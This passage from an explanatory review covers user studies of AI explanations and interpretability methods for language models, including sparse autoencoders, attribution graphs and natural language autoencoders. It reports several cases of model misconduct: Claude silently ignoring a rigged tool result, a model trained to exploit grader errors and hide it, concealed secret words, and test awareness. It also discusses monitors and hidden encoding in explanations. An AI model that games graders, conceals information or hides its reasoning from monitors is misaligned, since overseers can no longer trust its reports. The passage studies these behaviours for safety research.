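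Every group in the experiment had both the AI and an explanation, so the results don't show how many cases the physicians would have diagnosed correctly on their own. Overreliance may therefore not account for all the wrong diagnoses. Radiologists prepared the boxes and similar cases by hand, so the results apply to well-made explanations rather than those a real network would produce.

### How small a gain could these studies detect?

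A gain of two or three percentage points could matter in cancer screening, but detecting one takes a large study. The two melanoma studies came closest to being able to detect a gain that small, because every doctor took part both with and without explanations. This keeps most of the differences in skill between doctors from affecting the comparison.

The two studies' results are compatible, although only the 2025 result was significant. Working back from the reported p-values gives a range from a loss of about one point to a gain of two or three for the 2024 study, and a gain of roughly half a point to five points for the 2025 study. A true gain of about two points would fit both. The 2025 study had no advance sample-size calculation. In its subgroup of 25 dermatologists who wore a dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, close to the overall gain, but the group was too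 small for the increase to be significant.

When planning their sample size, Bogani and colleagues calculated that 340 people would give them an 82% chance of detecting a small effect, in which the difference between kinds of support depended on the type of item and whether the AI was right. Their experiments were less sensitive for a simple comparison of two groups. A difference of five points was just significant with emails, and one of six points was not significant with sparrows. The experiments could easily have missed a real gain of two to four points from the concepts.

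The other studies could detect only large effects. Furby and colleagues had six experts per group, so they had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 13 points or more. Spitzer and colleagues divided their radiologists among four groups, and the plausible range for the gain from step-by-step reasoning over a diagnosis alone was 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Overreliance is even harder to measure, because only cases where the AI is wrong can show it. In the experiment with marked regions and similar cases, 220 physicians produced 429 diagnoses after wrong advice, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than roughly 12 points between the two groups. Researchers could include more wrong answers, but people might then learn to distrust the AI, and it would no longer resemble one a hospital would want to use.

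## Does the same form work for language models?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. At every layer it holds a list of activations for each token, much as an image network does for each position in a picture. In a where-and-what explanation of a language model, the location is a token and the content is a description of an internal feature active there. Researchers can now produce these explanations for large models, but few experiments appear to have tested whether they help people.

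### Heatmaps over words

The simplest explanation is again a heatmap, which shades each word by how much it affected the output, with darker red for words that mattered more. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read these heatmaps correctly by showing 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews. The workers believed an AI had judged whether each review was positive or negative, and they rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to its judgment.

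The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so only the shade should have affected the ratings. The shade had by far the largest effect, but people were also partly reporting what they would have found important themselves. They rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, and words in long sentences as less important. They also gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. One participant rated a full stop only 3, despite its red shading, because it was unclear why punctuation would matter.

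Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking AI, and then with 60 English speakers and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments. In the third, some sentences had a small bar for each word instead of a coloured background. The bars removed the effect of word length, probably because long words no longer got a larger patch of colour, but most of the other distortions remained. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that the surrounding words also influence the ratings.

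### Turning a heatmap into a sentence

A sentence might be easier to read than a row of coloured words. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of writing such a sentence. The first inserts the highest-scoring words into a template. The second gives GPT-3.5 the text, with each word's score in brackets, and asks it to explain the prediction.

BERT, an older language model, sorted film reviews into positive and negative and news articles into four topics. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read each text with one explanation, predicted BERT's answer and rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

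| Texts and measure | Heatmap | Template sentence | GPT-3.5 sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT's answer predicted | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews, helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| News articles, BERT's answer predicted | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News articles, helpfulness | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |

People found GPT-3.5's sentences the most helpful for both film reviews and news articles. They predicted best with those sentences for the film reviews, but slightly worse than with the other two for the news articles.

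GPT-3.5 also misreported the heatmaps. For one news article, it named "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest scores. In a film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Some words had negative scores, which count against the prediction. GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly in its explanations for news, but in only 72.5% of its explanations for reviews, where a negative score is easy to confuse with a negative opinion.

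The template sentences can't make such mistakes, because they only quote high-scoring words. But they leave out other words, and Feldhus and colleagues measure their coverage, which is the quoted words' share of the total score. In the phrase "definitely a girl movie", the words score 0.75, 0.14, −0.31 and 0.15. Ignoring the signs, the scores add up to 1.35, so a sentence that quotes only "definitely" has a coverage of 0.75 / 1.35, or 56%.

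The good result for film reviews may not mean that people understood BERT better. GPT-3.5 knew BERT's answer when it wrote its explanations. The researchers deleted the answer and close synonyms, but readers could still have guessed it from the tone. Colin and colleagues had avoided this problem with images by hiding the explanations during the test. Feldhus and colleagues also had no group that predicted without an explanation, so it is unclear whether any of the three kinds of explanation helped.

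Neither kind of sentence describes what BERT detected in a word. GPT-3.5 was drawing on its own knowledge of English when it wrote that certain words suggest positive emotions. An explanation of what a model detected has to start from that model's activations.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder, the small extra network that can also find concepts in vision models, splits the activations at a token into features. It works as follows:

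1. Researchers run the language model on a large collection of text and save the list of activations, h, at each token.
2. The first half of the autoencoder turns h into a much longer list of feature amounts, a₁, a₂ and so on. None is negative and nearly all are zero.
3. The second half multiplies each amount by a direction that belongs to the feature (d₁, d₂ and so on) and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, ĥ.
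4. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction accurate with few features.

In a common version, step 4 minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

where λ sets how strongly to discourage the use of many features. Suppose a layer has only two units, and the autoencoder has three features: "rabbits" = (1, 0), "rhymes" = (0, 1) and "carrots" = (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations (3, 4) from 3 units of "rabbits" and 4 of "rhymes", or from 5 units of "carrots". Both are exact, but the amounts add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours "carrots" alone.

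The autoencoder finds features but doesn't name them. Another language model reads the passages in which a feature was most active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short label for it. MILAN describes the units of image networks in much the same way.

To score the label, a model given only the label predicts how active the feature will be at each token of a new passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 4 on the words "The old rabbit chased hares". A model given the label "the word rabbit" might predict 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 0.92. Given "rabbits and hares", it might predict 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, for a correlation of 0.995. The first label misses half of what the feature detects but still scores well, so one passage is not enough to judge a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders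 Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that even a label with a good score may fail on a different kind of text.

A feature's label describes what the feature represents, and colouring the tokens where it is active shows where it occurs. Together they correspond to a concept map with reference examples, except that they show where the feature was present, not whether the model used it there.

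Researchers disagree about whether this extra network is necessary. Colin and colleagues found that people recognise mixtures of channels more easily than single channels. But Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for jumbled units and can study most units directly. The essay re-examines GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of them were. The essay is informal and its argument is a working hypothesis, but Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose single units in language models by looking at the passages that activated each unit most and at automatically generated descriptions. These units usually detected harmful text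 better than a keyword search, though not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Linking features into a path

A list of active features doesn't show how they led to the answer. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace this for a single output:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active at which tokens.
2. Estimate how much each active feature contributed to the features in later layers and to the output.
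3. Remove the weak links and group similar features together.

What remains is a diagram in which every node has a label and a token, and every arrow has a strength.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph to investigate an odd response by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked Claude to solve a simple arithmetic problem, whose answer is 491, by running code, but they had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different result.

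The graph showed features for "ends with 91" at the tokens of the original problem, before Claude had used the tool, and a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "91" features contributed more. Claude had apparently worked out the sum while reading the question and then relied on its own result.

A heatmap over the words could have marked the problem and the tool's result, but it couldn't have shown that Claude had already computed an answer by the end of the problem, because that answer, 491, didn't appear anywhere in the prompt. Unlike a location in a heatmap, a location in an attribution graph is where the model holds a piece of information, which may have come from several earlier words.

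Attribution graphs depend on the features they are built from. The autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so part of the path may be missing, and a poor feature label will mislead the reader. The graphs are also hard to read. Anthropic admits in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of newer work, that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

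### Translating activations into text

Several newer methods train a language model to describe activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call theirs a natural language autoencoder, and it consists of two altered copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the activations from one token at one layer, in place of an ordinary word, and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
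2. The reconstructor reads only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of the text.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activations would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

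This formula doesn't reward text for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser began to produce garbled text while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written of the text leading up to each token. The verbaliser learned to write ordinary English from these summaries and continued to do so afterwards.

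Other methods, called activation oracles, answer questions about a model's activations, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. Researchers train them on cases where they know the answer. Asking questions is convenient, but a question can prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such systems and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10%. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models on the results of existing explanation procedures. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses small adapters to connect one describer to several models.

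The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a simpler method that reads out individual words instead of writing paragraphs. It applies a single fixed calculation at each layer, which leaves less room for invention than letting a language model write freely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that leaves out noisy parts of the text when fitting the lens.

### Checking the translations

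The first danger is that the verbaliser might encode information in its word choice or the order of its paragraphs, where the reconstructor could use it but a person would not notice it. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

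The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation could change what Claude did. Claude was completing a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of this line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude was planning its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the old and new explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations at that point. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

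Perhaps adding "mouse" to the explanation just made Claude more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also described a reward for even numbers, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, this is better evidence that the explanation had captured something Claude was using. However, Claude's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

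The explanations also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one explanation mentioned a chronicle that the text never named. Statements were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. The researchers recommend reading the explanations for their themes and checking important claims by other means.

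In their tests, the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased during training, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. The two studies used different models and measures, so both results could be right. The second study proposes a training method in which the text has to identify a range of possible activations instead of a single list. This slowed the growth of unsupported details.

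A description can also get a good reconstruction score while leaving out what a reader wants to know. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The descriptions were distinctive enough to pick out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers trained on the activations were better than the describer at sorting them into categories.

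#### Claims about what the model thinks

A reader can check a statement about the input against the text but can't inspect the model's beliefs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the explanations to find out whether Claude suspected it was being tested, they therefore changed the conditions and checked whether the explanations changed as expected. The explanations mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and tended to mention it less when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

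In 7 of 16 kinds of test, the explanations suggested suspicion in more than 5% of conversations, although Claude never expressed any in writing. The explanations also suggested suspicion in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing tests. These figures can be used to compare situations, but not to estimate the chance that Claude held a particular belief. In one test, Claude expressed suspicion more often than the explanations revealed it, perhaps because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

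Models trained to conceal a secret word provide a more direct check. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used such models, trained by other researchers, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and translated the difference into text. The text revealed the secret word for most of the models.

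Researchers can also use a guess from an explanation to find evidence outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that Claude had inferred from slight evidence that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found questions that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

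### Do these explanations help anyone audit a model?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help AI agents audit a model, that is, investigate why it misbehaves. The agents examined a version of Claude that had learned to exploit known errors in the program that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An audit succeeded if the agent discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such errors.

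Agents with no access to the training data sometimes succeeded just by talking to the model and reading the translated activations. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected the habits. Translated activations helped agents find that idea, but did not help them find significantly more of the habits. The translated activations did not help when agents could search just the early training texts, because the answer was easy to find there.

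Translating a whole conversation also becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, because translation produces about 500 tokens of text for each token it explains. A monitor for a running model therefore has to translate only selected tokens or use a method that needs less compute.

Anthropic nevertheless uses such tools in monitors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team turned from fully explaining neural networks to safety work with earlier benefits. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. The need is also growing, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. But Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*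 had described a similar turn to practical problems by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

This evidence doesn't show whether the explanations help people. Schuff and colleagues tested how people read heatmaps over words, and Feldhus and colleagues tested predictions with ten participants. Few controlled experiments seem to ask people to predict or audit a model using labelled features, attribution graphs or translated activations. The success of AI agents may not carry over to people, because an agent can read and compare hundreds of explanations without getting tired. People may also be more easily persuaded by a fluent but false detail. Feldhus and colleagues' participants preferred GPT-3.5's sentences even for the news articles, where they predicted slightly worse with them.

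The audit could be repeated with people. Each participant would investigate a model, and one group would have only the conversation, another heatmaps over the words, and others labelled features or translated activations. Some models would have a planted fault and others would not, to test whether the explanations help people find real problems or just make them more suspicious.
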